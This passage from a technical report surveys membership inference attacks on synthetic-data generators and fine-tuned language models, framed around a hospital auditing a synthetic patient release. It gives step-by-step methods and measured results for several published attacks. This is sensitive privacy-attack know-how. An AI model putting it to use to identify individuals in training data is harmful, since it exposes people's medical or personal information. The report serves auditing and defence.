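For each group, the attacker trains a new network from random starting weights for 1,000 steps, makes four attempts and keeps the best. If the remaining error is small, the attacker labels the whole group as members. One set of weights has to work for every record in the group, so the network can share information between records, unlike a direct search, which finds each record's code separately.

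Liu and colleagues also tested generators trained on photographs of 500 celebrities, 25 of each. Against the GAN, the attack's AUC was 0.53 with one picture of a person and 0.71 with 16. Against the VAE, it rose from 0.58 to 0.79.

Part of this gain may come from having more evidence. The comparison methods scored each image separately, so the experiments don't show whether averaging those scores over a group would have done as well. On digits the shared network probably contributed, because the single-image attack on the GAN was no better than guessing and averaging its scores would not have helped.

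Liu and colleagues estimate from the digit experiments that a generator needs about 1,000 × n training records to keep the AUC of an attack on groups of n records below 0.75. By this rule, the hospital's 2,000 records would protect a patient with two records but not one with five. The rule is too optimistic for some data. Their X-ray GAN was trained on 1,000 scans, which should have been enough to protect a single scan, but the attack reached an AUC of 0.85.

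### When the training set contains all of a person's images

Chen and colleagues compared two ways of choosing 20,000 training faces. In one, they picked photographs at random, so some pictures of a person could be members and others non-members. In the other, they picked people and included all of their photographs. Attacks were stronger with the second method, where the AUC rose from 0.54 to 0.59 with weight access to PGGAN and from 0.53 to 0.60 with input access to WGANGP. The calibration results for faces above also come from the second method.

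The likely reason is that a generator learns what a person looks like as well as what a photograph looks like. When training photographs are selected at random, the generator can also imitate non-member photographs of people it has trained on, which makes those photographs look like members. Random selection therefore understates the risk to a person, who cares little which of her photographs the developer used.

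Webster, Rabin and colleagues (2021), in *This Person (Probably) Exists. Identity Membership Attacks Against GAN Generated Faces*, asked whether a person was in the training set. Their attacker can query the generator and has photographs of many people, but the generator was not trained on any of those photographs.

1. Train a face recogniser on the attacker's own photographs. Theirs covered 8,631 people and recognised them correctly 86.1% of the time.
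2. Draw twice as many generated faces as there are people, about 17,000, and let the recogniser assign each face to the person it most resembles.
3. Count the faces assigned to each person. The average is two.
4. Name the people whose count exceeds a threshold, such as 20.

The table shows the results at this threshold for StyleGAN trained on different numbers of people, with about 350 photographs of each person. The attacker does not need to know how many people were in the training set.

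| People in the training set | Named people who were in it | People in it whom the attack named | Correct names by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 24.6% | 56.7% | 0.35% |
| 111 | 69.5% | 36.9% | 1.3% |
| 220 | 75.5% | 16.8% | 2.6% |
| 440 | 42.9% | 2.7% | 5.1% |
| 880 | 14.3% | 0.3% | 10.2% |

With 111 people in the training set, the attack identified 59 people as members, and 41 of them were. The 18 false positives are 0.2% of the roughly 8,500 people outside the training set. With 880 people in the training set, the attack performed close to guessing.

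A large training set did not protect people who appeared in it much more often than others. In a second experiment, StyleGAN was trained on 2,000 people with 20 photographs each and another 80 people with 300 each. At the same threshold, the attack found 18 of the 80, and 56% of its identifications were correct, compared with about 1% for guessing. A hospital that stores one record per visit faces the same problem with patients who have come in dozens of times, and it could limit the number of records per patient before training.

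Stopping the training earlier also helped. Beyond about 17,000 training iterations, StyleGAN's image quality stopped improving while the attack's precision kept rising.

The attack needs a recogniser that can link different records of the same person, so it suits faces, scans and other biometric data. In a table with one row per patient, identity membership and ordinary membership are the same. The attack can find only people whom the attacker already suspects and has photographs of.

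### Why identity tests need a baseline

A simpler test compares each published face with every training photograph and counts close matches. *Unveiling Synthetic Faces* (2024) applied this test to six synthetic face data sets, made with GANs and diffusion models, and reported matches in all six that reveal information about the training data.

Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Similarity Is Leakage*, found that such tests also indicate leakage from photographs that the generator never used. They applied a similarity threshold that wrongly matches two different people in 0.1% of comparisons. For several pairs of a synthetic data set and an unrelated real one, 100% of the synthetic faces had a match above this threshold. This is probably partly because each face is compared with so many photographs. Comparing one synthetic face with 494,000 real photographs at an error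 rate of 0.1% produces about 494 false matches.

The result also depended heavily on the recogniser. For one synthetic data set, the share of faces that seemed to leak from the same real collection was 0.3% with one recogniser and 97.4% with another.

Their remedy resembles calibration. For each real photograph, they find the most similar photograph of a different person in the same collection, which shows how alike unrelated people normally look. They then calculate the chance that a random synthetic face is closer to its nearest real photograph than a random real photograph is to its nearest photograph of a different person. A value of 50% means no excess similarity. They averaged this measure over five recognisers and identified leakage in three of nine synthetic data sets.

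Borsukiewicz and colleagues compare real people with each other because the developers of those data sets usually held no photographs out of training. A hospital that has held out 2,000 patients can compare the synthetic records directly with theirs.

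## Testing diffusion and language models by their training loss

Diffusion models and language models generate records with the same network that learned a prediction task from the training data. Anyone who holds that network can repeat the task on any record and measure the error, which tends to be lower for members. A developer who trains a GAN can delete the discriminator and still have a working generator, but diffusion models and language models usually have no comparable part to delete.

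### Scoring a record by how well the model removes noise

To train a diffusion model, the developer takes a real record x, draws a vector of standard Gaussian noise ε of the same length and mixes the two:

x_t = √a_t × x + √(1 − a_t) × ε

The time step t sets the mixture. In the first steps a_t is close to 1 and the record is almost intact, while at the last step almost nothing but noise remains. The network ε_θ receives the noisy record and the step, and predicts the noise. The loss is the squared error of that prediction:

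ℓ(x, t, ε) = ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

The hospital generates a synthetic patient by starting from pure noise and using the network to remove it in many small steps. An attacker with the weights can instead mix noise into the woman's record, run the network once and calculate the loss.

Suppose her record has two columns, scaled so that the average patient has 0 in each, and her values are 1.0 and −0.5. The attacker picks a step with a_t = 0.64, so the multipliers are 0.8 for the record and 0.6 for the noise, and draws the noise (0.5, −1.0). The noisy record is (1.1, −1.0). If the network predicts the noise as (0.4, −0.9), the loss is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. If it predicts (0.1, −0.6), the loss is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. If the hospital trained on her record, the lower loss is the more likely of the two.

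Do and Alabi (2026), in *DIME*, explain the difference by working out what a perfectly trained network would predict. For a noisy input g, the answer is

(g − √a_t × m(g)) / √(1 − a_t)

where m(g) is a weighted average of the training records. Record xᵢ gets a weight proportional to exp(−‖g − √a_t xᵢ‖² / (2(1 − a_t))), so records that could easily have produced g count most. The network in effect guesses which training record it is looking at and treats the rest as noise. With little noise, a member's own record takes nearly all the weight and the prediction is almost exact. For a non-member, the nearest training record takes the weight, and the network mistakes the difference between the two people for noise.

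The table shows this for a network trained perfectly on one column of data from two patients, whose values are 0 and 2. The noise drawn is 1 in every case.

| Amount of noise | Loss of the member with value 0 | Loss of a non-member with value 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Little (a_t = 0.99) | 0.00 | 24.8 |
| Much (a_t = 0.36) | 0.79 | 0.49 |

With a lot of noise, either training patient could plausibly be the source, and in this draw the non-member has the lower loss. An attacker therefore does better with early time steps and several noise draws. Real networks don't separate people as sharply as in the first row. On image models, Do and Alabi found that attacks tended to work best early but not at the very first steps, because a network of ordinary size cannot reproduce the abrupt jumps of a perfect network.

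The attack needs only a service that accepts a noisy record and a time step and returns the predicted noise, so it works without the model's weights. The table compares three such tests on a model trained on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images.

| Test | Calls to the model per image | AUC | True positive rate at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 1 | 0.84 | 6.6% |
| SecMI | About 12 | 0.89 | 10.5% |
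| DIME | 11 | 0.93 | 47.2% |

SecMI adds noise using the model's own predictions, removes one step of it and measures how far the result is from where it started. DIME also estimates how widely the training records near the candidate are scattered. If the training values are −1 and 1, a non-member at 0 equals their average and looks perfectly reconstructed, so only the scatter shows that it is a non-member. DIME's AUC is only 0.09 higher than that of the plain loss, but it finds seven times as many members at a 1% false positive rate. Do and Alabi tuned every test on labelled members and non-members of the target model's training set, which an auditor has but the insurer does not.

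Do and Alabi compared five tests on a model trained on 1,000 faces, and the AUCs ranged from 0.75 to 0.87. When they trained with differential privacy, at epsilons of 1, 4 and 10, the AUCs fell to between 0.48 and 0.53, which is about chance.

### The MIDST challenge on tables

The hospital's data is a table, and the best public test of diffusion models for tables is MIDST, a competition that the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI institute, ran for the SaTML 2025 conference. Shafieinejad, He and colleagues (2026) report on it in *MIDST Challenge at SaTML 2025*.

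The organisers trained three kinds of generator on bank transactions from Berka, a public data set from a Czech bank, using 20,000 transactions per model. TabDDPM runs diffusion directly on the rows. TabSyn first compresses each row into a latent code with a VAE, then runs diffusion on the codes. ClavaDDPM generates several linked tables. Each kind had 30 practice models, whose training records the organisers revealed, 20 models for a live scoreboard and 20 for the final ranking. Each model came with a set of challenge records, exactly half of them members, and entrants gave a confidence between 0 and 1 that each record was a member.

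Entrants in all tracks received synthetic data from all 70 models and the training records of the 30 practice models. Entrants in the white-box tracks also received the trained models. The software was public, so black-box entrants still knew the publisher's method. In this report's terms, they had file-only access plus the method and a large supply of labelled practice data.

The score was the true positive rate at a 10% false positive rate, pooled over the 20 final models. Guessing scores 10%.

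| Track | Best score | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| White-box, single table | 46% | 39% |
| White-box, several tables | 35% | None clearly better than guessing |
| Black-box, single table | 25% | 22% |
| Black-box, several tables | 23% | 20% |

A 10% false positive rate is a lenient standard for an attack. If the insurer ran the best white-box attack on its list of 100,000 people, it would name 920 of the 2,000 patients and 9,800 other people, so about 9% of the names would be correct. With the best black-box attack, about 5% would be correct. Both figures are higher than the 2% of people on the list who are patients, but neither attack identifies anyone with confidence.

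The single-table scores also describe the weaker of two generators, because the ranking counted each entrant's better result on TabDDPM or TabSyn, and most entrants attacked only TabDDPM. MIDST tested membership for individual rows rather than people. Berka has about a million transactions from some 5,300 clients, so a client has close to 200 rows on average in the full table, but nobody measured how well an attacker could tell whether a client was in the training data.

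### How the winning attack combines many losses

A team from Carnegie Mellon University won all four tracks with a method described in *Winning the MIDST Challenge* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2025). They first tried SecMI, which did little better than guessing against TabDDPM. The plain loss, computed with one fixed noise draw and one time step, worked much better but depended heavily on the draw. Across 1,000 draws, the AUC ranged from chance level to partial success. An attacker cannot tell which draws are good without knowing the members, so the team used many at once.

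1. Fix 300 noise draws and seven time steps between 5 and 100.
2. Calculate the loss of a record for every combination, which gives 2,100 numbers.
3. Do this for 6,000 records from each practice model, where membership is known.
4. Train a small neural network with three layers to predict membership from the 2,100 numbers, using 20 practice models for training and 10 to check it.
5. Calculate the same numbers for the challenge records on the target model and read off the network's confidence.

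For ClavaDDPM they used 500 draws. The table gives the scores with the weights.

| Attack | TabDDPM, AUC | TabDDPM, score | ClavaDDPM, AUC | ClavaDDPM, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss at one time step (t = 50), one noise draw | 0.670 | 24.7% | 0.617 | 22.1% |
| The same with the best of 1,000 draws | 0.726 | 36.3% | 0.641 | 28.9% |
| All losses, read by the small network | 0.787 | 44.8% | 0.720 | 32.2% |

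At t = 1,000, where the record has vanished in the noise, the AUC of a single loss was exactly 0.500.

In the black-box tracks, attackers have no access to the target network, so Wu and colleagues trained a new diffusion model on the target's synthetic data, with the same settings, and used its losses. LOGAN's substitute discriminator uses the same idea. In *MIA-EPT*, German, Samira and colleagues (2025) measured the black-box version's AUC at 0.630 against TabDDPM and 0.618 against ClavaDDPM. These figures come from a different set of test models than the 0.787 and 0.720 above, so the gap is approximate.

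German and colleagues took second place in the multi-table black-box track with an attack that needs less computation and doesn't train a diffusion model on the target's data. For each column, they train a model on the synthetic data to predict that column from the others, then apply it to the candidate record. If the generator has memorised the woman's record, her tumour type should be easier to predict from her other values. A classifier trained on the practice data turns the prediction errors across all columns into a membership score. On ClavaDDPM, the attack found 22.0% of members at a 10% false positive rate, compared with 22.4% for the winner's attack.

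### Why an attack built for images failed on tables

Wu and colleagues attributed SecMI's failure to the different structure of tabular data, but did not say which difference matters. Cheng and Bahmani (2025) offer a more specific explanation in *Membership Inference over Diffusion-models-based Synthetic Tabular Data*, a student course project. Their first version added up SecMI's errors over the whole record, as the original attack does, and performed close to random guessing. Their second version gave each column's error separately to a small network, and reached an AUC of 0.97 on a table of online shoppers and 0.83 on a table of credit card clients.

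Most columns had nearly the same error for members and non-members, but a few had consistently higher error for non-members. Summing the error over all columns hides the difference in those few. This fits the success of Wu and colleagues, who used a network to select which losses to weigh. An auditor who uses only the summed error could clear a generator that leaks badly.

In the same project, the attack was much more successful when the training set was smaller. At a 1% false positive rate, it identified 5.7% of the members when TabDDPM was trained on 27,000 credit card clients, and 94.4% when it was trained on about 11,000. These are worst cases, because the students trained the attack network on labelled records of the target model itself and ran TabDDPM for 50,000 epochs. For the smaller tables, the test sets held only about 1,000 non-members, so a 1% false positive rate corresponds to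 about ten people. Still, the hospital has only 2,000 records, so it should expect a rate closer to 94.4% than to 5.7%.

### How far the leak depends on the data and the generator

*FERMI* (Mahyar, Shafieinejad and colleagues, 2026) tests a loss attack like that of Wu and colleagues, with access to the model weights, on three kinds of diffusion model and three data sets: Berka, Instacart shopping orders and Californian census records. TabDiff handles numbers and categories in one process. The figures are true positive rates at a 10% false positive rate.

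| Data | TabDDPM | TabDiff | TabSyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berka | 38.8% | 25.8% | 13.6% |
| Instacart | 80.6% | 17.8% | 10.8% |
| California | 64.0% | 51.2% | 11.2% |

MIDST used only Berka, the mildest of the three datasets for TabDDPM. A hospital that took the 46% as typical could be far off in either direction.

On the census data, Mahyar and colleagues also attacked TabDDPM using only its synthetic rows and reference data, by training a new diffusion model on those rows. The true positive rate fell from 64.0% to 34.8%. At a 1% false positive rate, it fell from 45.6% to 25.0%, which is still a serious leak. On the insurer's list, the attack would flag 1,480 names, 500 of them patients. This estimate is rough because each target had only 100 non-members.

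Training on linked tables can make membership easier to infer. When Mahyar and colleagues trained TabDDPM on Berka transactions joined with the columns of a related table, and the attacker knew those columns too, the rate rose from 38.8% to 77.2%. In MIDST, however, white-box scores were lower for several tables (35%) than for one (46%). MIDST's challenge records came from the transactions table alone, and Mahyar and colleagues point out that no entrant made real use of the other tables. A hospital that joins patients to their prescriptions before training should test the joined version and not rely on the MIDST figure.

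TabSyn is the exception. Mahyar and colleagues found that attacks on it performed near chance on every data set, as did Cheng and Bahmani. Both suggest that compressing the rows into latent codes removes the traces of individual records. Shafieinejad and colleagues leave open whether this is the reason or whether researchers have put less effort into attacking such models. I would not base a release decision on either explanation, because the loss test is only one test. TabSyn contains a VAE, so the hospital can also run the reconstruction attack on the VAE's encoder and decoder.

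### Testing a language model by the probability of a text

A hospital that wants to publish synthetic discharge letters as well as tables would fine-tune an existing language model on its real letters. A language model predicts each token (a word or part of one) from the tokens before it, and its loss on a text is the sum of −log P(token | earlier tokens). An attacker who can see these probabilities can calculate the loss for any letter.

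Like the distances in GAN-Leaks, the raw loss needs calibration. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to private synthetic data, notes that plain loss tests often fail on large language models and that comparing the loss with that of shadow models works better. Some recent tests need no shadow models. The test in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) compares the fine-tuned model with its original at the tokens the model gets wrong. It finds 14.0% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 1.8% for earlier work.

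In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) asked how much of this signal remains when the attacker has only the synthetic text. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open language model, on 43,296 excerpts from film reviews and, separately, on 120,000 news articles. Their test records were 1,000 canaries, texts planted for the audit. Each canary had a 50% chance of being included in the training data, and those included appeared 12 times. The fine-tuned model then generated as many synthetic texts as there were real ones.

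With the model, the attacker's signal is the probability it gives to the canary. Without it, the attacker counts pairs of neighbouring words in the synthetic text and estimates how likely word w is to follow word v:

P(w | v) = (count of "v w" + 1) / (count of v + V)

V is the number of different words. Multiplying these probabilities over the words of the canary gives the canary's probability. In both cases the attacker divides the result by the average from four reference models, two trained with the canary and two without.

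For example, suppose "left" occurs 400 times in the hospital's synthetic letters, "left hepatectomy" occurs nine times and V is 9,600. The estimate is 10/10,000, or 0.001. If "left" is equally common in the reference letters but the pair occurs four times, their estimate is 0.0005. This pair alone doubles the score of a letter that contains it, and the letter's many other pairs also affect the score.

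| Training data | Canaries | AUC with the model | AUC with text only | Found at 1% false positives, with the model | Found at 1% false positives, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Real sentences | 0.911 | 0.741 | 14.8% | 10.4% |
| Film reviews | Generated, hard to predict | 0.999 | 0.620 | 97.2% | 4.2% |
| News | Real articles | 0.993 | 0.676 | 94.1% | 5.0% |
| News | Generated, hard to predict | 0.996 | 0.654 | 95.5% | 4.9% |

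Withholding the model thus removed most but not all of the signal. Meeus and colleagues had to plant a canary 8 to 16 times as often for the text-only attack to match the attack on the model. A patient whose letters repeat the same unusual history at every visit comes closer to that level of repetition than a patient with a single letter.

Searching the synthetic letters for copied sentences would not find the leak. Meeus and colleagues counted how many word pairs from a 50-word canary appeared in the synthetic text. The average was 29.6 when the model had trained on the canary and 28.0 when it had not. For runs of eight words, the average was 0.1 in both cases. Scoring canaries by their similarity to the closest synthetic texts did worse than counting pairs, with AUCs between 0.51 and 0.60.

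Both attackers are stronger than most outsiders because they know the training procedure, the prompt and all the private data except the canaries. That is reasonable for an audit, but the text-only figures do not show what an insurer could learn by downloading the synthetic text.

They are not an upper limit either, because word pairs are a crude model of language. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, fine-tuned a second large language model on the synthetic text and used that to score the canaries:

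score = log P(canary | second model) − log P(canary | original model)

They tested it on Google's Gemma 3, fine-tuned on company emails, with 3,000 canaries in the training data, 3,000 left out and 100,000 synthetic emails. The second model was far better than word pairs at telling the two groups of canaries apart. Given the first 50 tokens of a canary, it also completed the last ten tokens correctly more often when the canary had been in the training data. It still did clearly worse than attacks with access to the fine-tuned model itself.

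A hospital that copies this test should follow the description rather than the pseudocode. The pseudocode adds the planted canaries to the second model's training data too, which would produce a near-perfect score even if the synthetic text leaked nothing.

### Where the order of access levels holds

More access gives a stronger attack on TabDDPM and language models, as it usually did on GANs, but the increases come at different levels of access. For these models, full-model access and weight access are the same, so sharing the model for others to draw samples from also gives them everything the loss test needs.

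An interface can allow these attacks without giving access to the weights. Meeus and colleagues' stronger attacker only queried the model for token probabilities, and DIME only needs noise predictions. A hospital that hosts its model should therefore return only finished text or rows. It is not known how much this kind of live sampling service leaks, because MIDST and the text experiments tested only access to the model and access to a fixed set of synthetic records.

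TabSyn does not follow this order. German and colleagues' attack, which uses only synthetic rows, found 15.0% of members on Berka at a 10% false positive rate, while Mahyar and colleagues found 13.6% with the weights. The difference is too small to show that having the weights hurts an attack, especially as German and colleagues reported the best of several configurations. But having the weights did not help, and an auditor who ran only the white-box test would have missed the small amount of leakage from the synthetic rows.

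Who is most at risk also depends on whether the model or only its synthetic text is released. In the experiments of Meeus and colleagues, an attacker with the model detected canaries more easily the harder they were to predict. An attacker with only the text could barely detect very unpredictable canaries, because the model had memorised them but almost never generated anything like them. In the synthetic film reviews, the easiest canaries to detect began with 30 words of a real review and ended with something surprising. A hospital that shares its language model should worry most about its most unusual letters. If it publishes only synthetic letters, it should check for real letters that start in an ordinary way and then mention something rare.

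## Testing the published samples alone

If the hospital withholds its model, the insurer still has the file of 10,000 synthetic patients. It may also have real records of similar people or know which software the hospital used. With either, it can learn more from the file than it could with the sample-based attacks described so far.

Those attacks made published files look fairly safe. Van Breugel and colleagues report that in a 2020 synthetic data competition at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, no attacker beat random guessing on even half of the data sets. They argue that such results are falsely reassuring because an attacker with some real data from the same population can do much better, and they developed the DOMIAS attack to try to show this.

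### Dividing by the density of real patients

Monte Carlo and GAN-Leaks tend to rank common kinds of patient high, whether they are members or not. DOMIAS corrects for this by dividing by the density of real patients:

score(x) = p_G(x) / p_R(x)

Here p_G(x) is the density of the generator's output around record x, and p_R(x) is the density of the real population around x. The attack has four steps.

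1. Fit a density model to the reference data.
2. Fit a second density model to the synthetic file.
3. Divide the second density by the first for each candidate record.
4. Name the candidates whose ratio exceeds a threshold, such as the median ratio.

Suppose the synthetic file has a density of 0.200 around a 68-year-old with the most common tumour and 0.006 around a 24-year-old with a rare one. An attack that uses only these densities scores the 68-year-old much higher as a likely member of the training data. If the real densities are 0.210 and 0.001, the ratios of synthetic to real density are 0.95 and 6, so DOMIAS ranks the 24-year-old first.

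The ratio also doesn't depend on how the attacker encodes the data. A density is an amount per unit, so it changes with the units. Take a blood value of 4, where the generated density is 0.06 and the real density 0.02. If the attacker converts the column to natural logarithms, a small interval around 4 becomes four times narrower, and the densities rise to 0.24 and 0.08. The difference between them grows from 0.04 to 0.16, but the ratio is 3 either way. In general, for any invertible conversion g,

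density of g(x) = density of x / |J(x)|

where J(x) is the derivative of g at x (for several columns, the determinant of the matrix of derivatives). The same |J(x)| divides both densities and cancels.

This proof concerns the true densities, but an attacker has only estimates, which do depend on the encoding. Ward and colleagues ran Gen-LRA, a related attack described below, on three encodings of the same tables. Its AUC against the generator TabSyn was 0.583 with numbered categories, 0.577 with VAE codes and 0.557 with PCA, so trying several encodings is still worthwhile.

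Van Breugel and colleagues estimated the densities with kernel density estimation and with BNAF, a neural network. Most of the improvement over older attacks came from dividing by the real density. BNAF improved the attack further when data were plentiful, but the kernel method was better on small samples, particularly for the denominator, where a small error can change the ratio a lot. Ward and colleagues found the kernel method better at exposing the generators that leaked most. It is also much faster. Golob, Pentyala and colleagues (2024) found in *Privacy Vulnerabilities in Marginals-based Synthetic Data* that, on 1,000 training records, DOMIAS took a few seconds with kernels and eight to nine hours with BNAF.

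On a table of Californian housing data, DOMIAS consistently beat LOGAN, Monte Carlo and both versions of GAN-Leaks against the generator TVAE. All the attacks improved when TVAE had fewer training records or trained for longer, and their scores fell to almost 0.5 when the training set was large. Van Breugel and colleagues also compared several generators with the crude alternative of publishing the real records with random noise added. For the same DOMIAS score, the noisy records were of better quality than the output of CTGAN, PATE-GAN and WGAN-GP. TVAE, PrivBayes and a normalising flow did better than those three.

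### A minority that older tests showed as safer

Van Breugel and colleagues then trained TVAE on a private table of about 40,000 heart-failure patients, with 35 columns. Patients who took angiotensin II receptor blockers, a blood-pressure medication, formed a small group that stood apart from the rest. DOMIAS identified members in this group more accurately than in the population as a whole. Most of the older attacks identified them less accurately, so an auditor using only those attacks would have concluded that the minority was safer than everyone else.

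The only older attack that detected the extra risk was the calibrated version of GAN-Leaks, which also uses reference data. Van Breugel and colleagues show that this version is a special case of the DOMIAS ratio, with infinitely narrow kernels. When they kept their density estimator but did not divide by the real density, the attack missed most of the extra risk.

The older attacks fail here because few synthetic records fall in a sparse region, even if the generator has overfitted to the people in it. The low scores reflect how rare the patients are. The hospital should calculate results separately for rare tumours and other small groups, using at least one attack that compares against real data.

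DOMIAS was also better at picking out a few members with confidence. The table gives the share of members among the 20% of records that each attack ranked highest, in a heart-failure test pool where half the records were members.

| Attack | Members among the top 20% |
|---|---|
| DOMIAS | 86% |
| GAN-Leaks | 75% |
| Monte Carlo | 74% |
| LOGAN, classifier trained with reference data | 73% |
| GAN-Leaks, calibrated | 57% |
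| LOGAN, substitute discriminator | 51% |

An 86% share in a balanced pool corresponds to a true positive rate of about 34% and a false positive rate of about 5.5%. At those rates, the insurer's list would include 690 of the 2,000 patients and 5,400 other people, so about 11% of the names would be correct.

### Gen-LRA: adding the record to the reference data

Ward and colleagues' own attack, Gen-LRA (Generative Likelihood Ratio Attack), also needs only the synthetic file and reference data. It measures how much better a density model of the reference data fits the synthetic file once the attacker adds the candidate record to the reference data. If the generator overfitted to the woman's record, synthetic patients will cluster around her, and a model that includes her will fit them better.

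1. Fit a kernel density model to the reference records.
2. Add the candidate record x and fit the model again.
3. Find the ten synthetic records closest to x.
4. For each of the ten, subtract the logarithm of its density under the first model from the logarithm under the second, and add up the results.

The attack works only if step 3 is limited to nearby records. When Ward and colleagues used the whole synthetic file instead, the AUC was 0.500, the same as random guessing, against every generator they tried.

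Ward (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Synthetic Data Under Conservative Threat Models*, works out what this score measures. With m reference records, it is approximately

(1/(m + 1)) × (sum of [K(s − x)/p_R(s) − 1] over the ten synthetic records s)

where K(s − x) is the height at s of a bell curve centred on x. Suppose m is 2,000 and a synthetic patient lies close enough to the candidate for K to be 0.5. In a sparse region, where p_R is 0.01, this synthetic patient adds about 0.024 to the score. In a crowded region, where p_R is 0.25, it adds 0.0005. A synthetic patient too far away to count subtracts 0.0005.

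Ward and colleagues argue that DOMIAS tests the wrong hypothesis, because it checks whether synthetic records are dense around the candidate rather than whether including the candidate changed anything. Gen-LRA's formula looks more like that of DOMIAS than this criticism suggests. Both add up bell curves that link the candidate to synthetic records, and both divide by the density of real records. Gen-LRA measures the real density at each synthetic neighbour instead of at the candidate, and ignores distant synthetic records. It also measures the candidate's influence on a stand-in density model, because the attacker cannot retrain the hospital's generator.

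### What the attacks scored on a fixed file

The file-only scores given earlier for LOGAN, Monte Carlo and GAN-Leaks come from the first version of the Gen-LRA paper (2025). Ward and colleagues ran seven attacks on nine generators and 15 public tabular datasets, with training sets of 250 to 4,000 records. The table gives the average AUC for five of the attacks. GAN-Leaks here scores a record by its plain distance to the closest synthetic record.

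| Generator | Gen-LRA | DOMIAS | GAN-Leaks | Monte Carlo | LOGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 0.679 | 0.632 | 0.665 | 0.625 | 0.505 |
| TabDDPM | 0.603 | 0.587 | 0.585 | 0.564 | 0.505 |
| TabSyn | 0.583 | 0.561 | 0.585 | 0.517 | 0.501 |
| ARF (random forests) | 0.562 | 0.534 | 0.533 | 0.527 | 0.504 |
| TVAE | 0.541 | 0.524 | 0.529 | 0.522 | 0.504 |
| Ads-GAN | 0.534 | 0.517 | 0.516 | 0.515 | 0.503 |
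| CTGAN | 0.533 | 0.515 | 0.513 | 0.511 | 0.504 |
| Normalising flow | 0.524 | 0.505 | 0.505 | 0.504 | 0.502 |
| PATE-GAN | 0.520 | 0.498 | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.502 |

Gen-LRA scored highest against every generator except TabSyn, where GAN-Leaks scored higher. That GAN-Leaks figure may be a copying error, because it is identical to the one for TabDDPM, including the standard deviation, and the paper ranks Gen-LRA first against every generator.

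LOGAN's scores of about 0.50 are for only one version of the attack, which trains a classifier to separate synthetic records from reference records. Ward and colleagues did not run the version that trains a substitute discriminator, but that version did no better in the heart-failure test, where it scored 51%.

Attacks on TabSyn's weights had performed near chance in the tests described in the previous section, but here Gen-LRA reached 0.583 against TabSyn without the weights, using the synthetic file and reference data. It scored lower against CTGAN and TVAE. Ward and colleagues' training sets were much smaller than the 20,000 records used in the MIDST challenge, which probably explains part of the difference from the earlier tests. The hospital's 2,000 records are closer to their setting.

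An average AUC between 0.52 and 0.68 sounds mild, but the gap between attacks is wider at low false positive rates.

| Attack | True positive rate at 0.1% false positives | At 1% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gen-LRA | 3.1% | 5.6% | 19.3% |
| GAN-Leaks | 1.6% | 3.6% | 15.3% |
| Monte Carlo | 0.3% | 1.4% | 12.0% |
| DOMIAS | 0.2% | 1.6% | 13.4% |
| LOGAN | 0.3% | 1.2% | 10.2% |

With Gen-LRA at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the insurer would flag 62 patients and 98 other people, so 39% of those flagged would be patients. With DOMIAS, it would flag four patients and 98 other people. The first column is the least reliable because a run with 250 non-members cannot measure a false positive rate of 0.1%.

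Ward and colleagues later enlarged the benchmark to 35 tables and 1,525 synthetic files. Gen-LRA was the best attack on more than twice as many files as any other attack. Ward adds that the distance attacks had good averages because of a few files in which the generator had nearly copied its training records. On most files these attacks did much worse, so an auditor who relies on distances alone will catch copying but miss looser clustering.

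### Training copies of the publisher's method

The attacks described so far ignore how the hospital made its file. An attacker who knows the software can also use it to train shadow models. Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2022) did this in *Synthetic Data – Anonymisation Groundhog Day* to learn how one person's presence in the training data changes the output. The attacker needs to know the training method and the sizes of the real and synthetic tables, and must also have reference data.

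1. Draw several training sets from the reference data, each as large as the hospital's.
2. Train a generator on each, draw synthetic files from it and label them "without her".
3. Add the woman's record to each training set, repeat step 2 and label the new files "with her".
4. Summarise every file as a short list of numbers, such as the averages of its columns, the counts of each category or the correlations between columns.
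5. Train a classifier to tell the two groups of summaries apart, and apply it to the file that the hospital published.

Stadler and colleagues attacked ten people in each of two tables, five chosen at random and five outliers with a rare category or an extreme value. The generators trained on 1,000 records, and the attacker had 10,000 reference records and ten shadow models. The random people were almost perfectly safe. In a table of Texas medical records, four of the five outliers were clearly exposed under all three generators tested. One of them had almost no protection under CTGAN, where the attacker's advantage was above 99.5 points out of 100.

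CTGAN's average AUC under Gen-LRA was only 0.533. The tables and the attacks differ, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but they show that an average AUC is a poor measure of a particular patient's risk. The hospital should run this attack on its most unusual patients first.

Simple generators do not avoid the problem. IndHist, one of the three, draws every column independently, but on the Adult table an attack that used correlations still had an advantage above 68 points against one outlier. Which outlier was most at risk changed with the generator and with the summary the attacker chose, so Stadler and colleagues conclude that a publisher cannot predict who will be exposed.

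Stadler and colleagues also used the attack to find mistakes in software that promised differential privacy. They tested public versions of PrivBayes and PATE-GAN at an epsilon of 0.1, which should limit the attacker's advantage to e^0.1 − 1, or about 10.5 points. For two of the five Texas outliers, the advantage was above 90 points. Both programs read the list of categories and the range of each numerical column directly from the real data, without adding noise. If only one patient has a certain tumour, that tumour can appear in the synthetic file only if she was in the training set. When Stadler and colleagues supplied the categories and ranges from outside, the advantage for most outliers fell back within the limit. The hospital can do the same by taking its tumour types from a public coding manual.

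Shadow models take a lot of compute because each person tested needs a new set of them. Golob and colleagues reduced the compute by using the same 500 shadow training sets for everyone, with each person included in a different random half of them.

### Predicting what the software measured

MAMA-MIA, the attack that Golob and colleagues propose, needs less computation to exploit knowledge of the generation method. It targets generators that count how often combinations of values occur in the real data, add noise to the counts for differential privacy, and produce records that match the noisy counts. Each table of counts is called a marginal. The generator measures only some of the possible marginals, and an attacker who knows which ones can look there for traces of the real data.

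1. Run the publisher's software about 50 times on samples of the reference data, and stop each run once it has chosen its marginals.
2. Count how often it chose each marginal F, and use the count as a weight w_F.
3. Score each candidate by comparing how common her combination of values is in the synthetic file and in the reference data:

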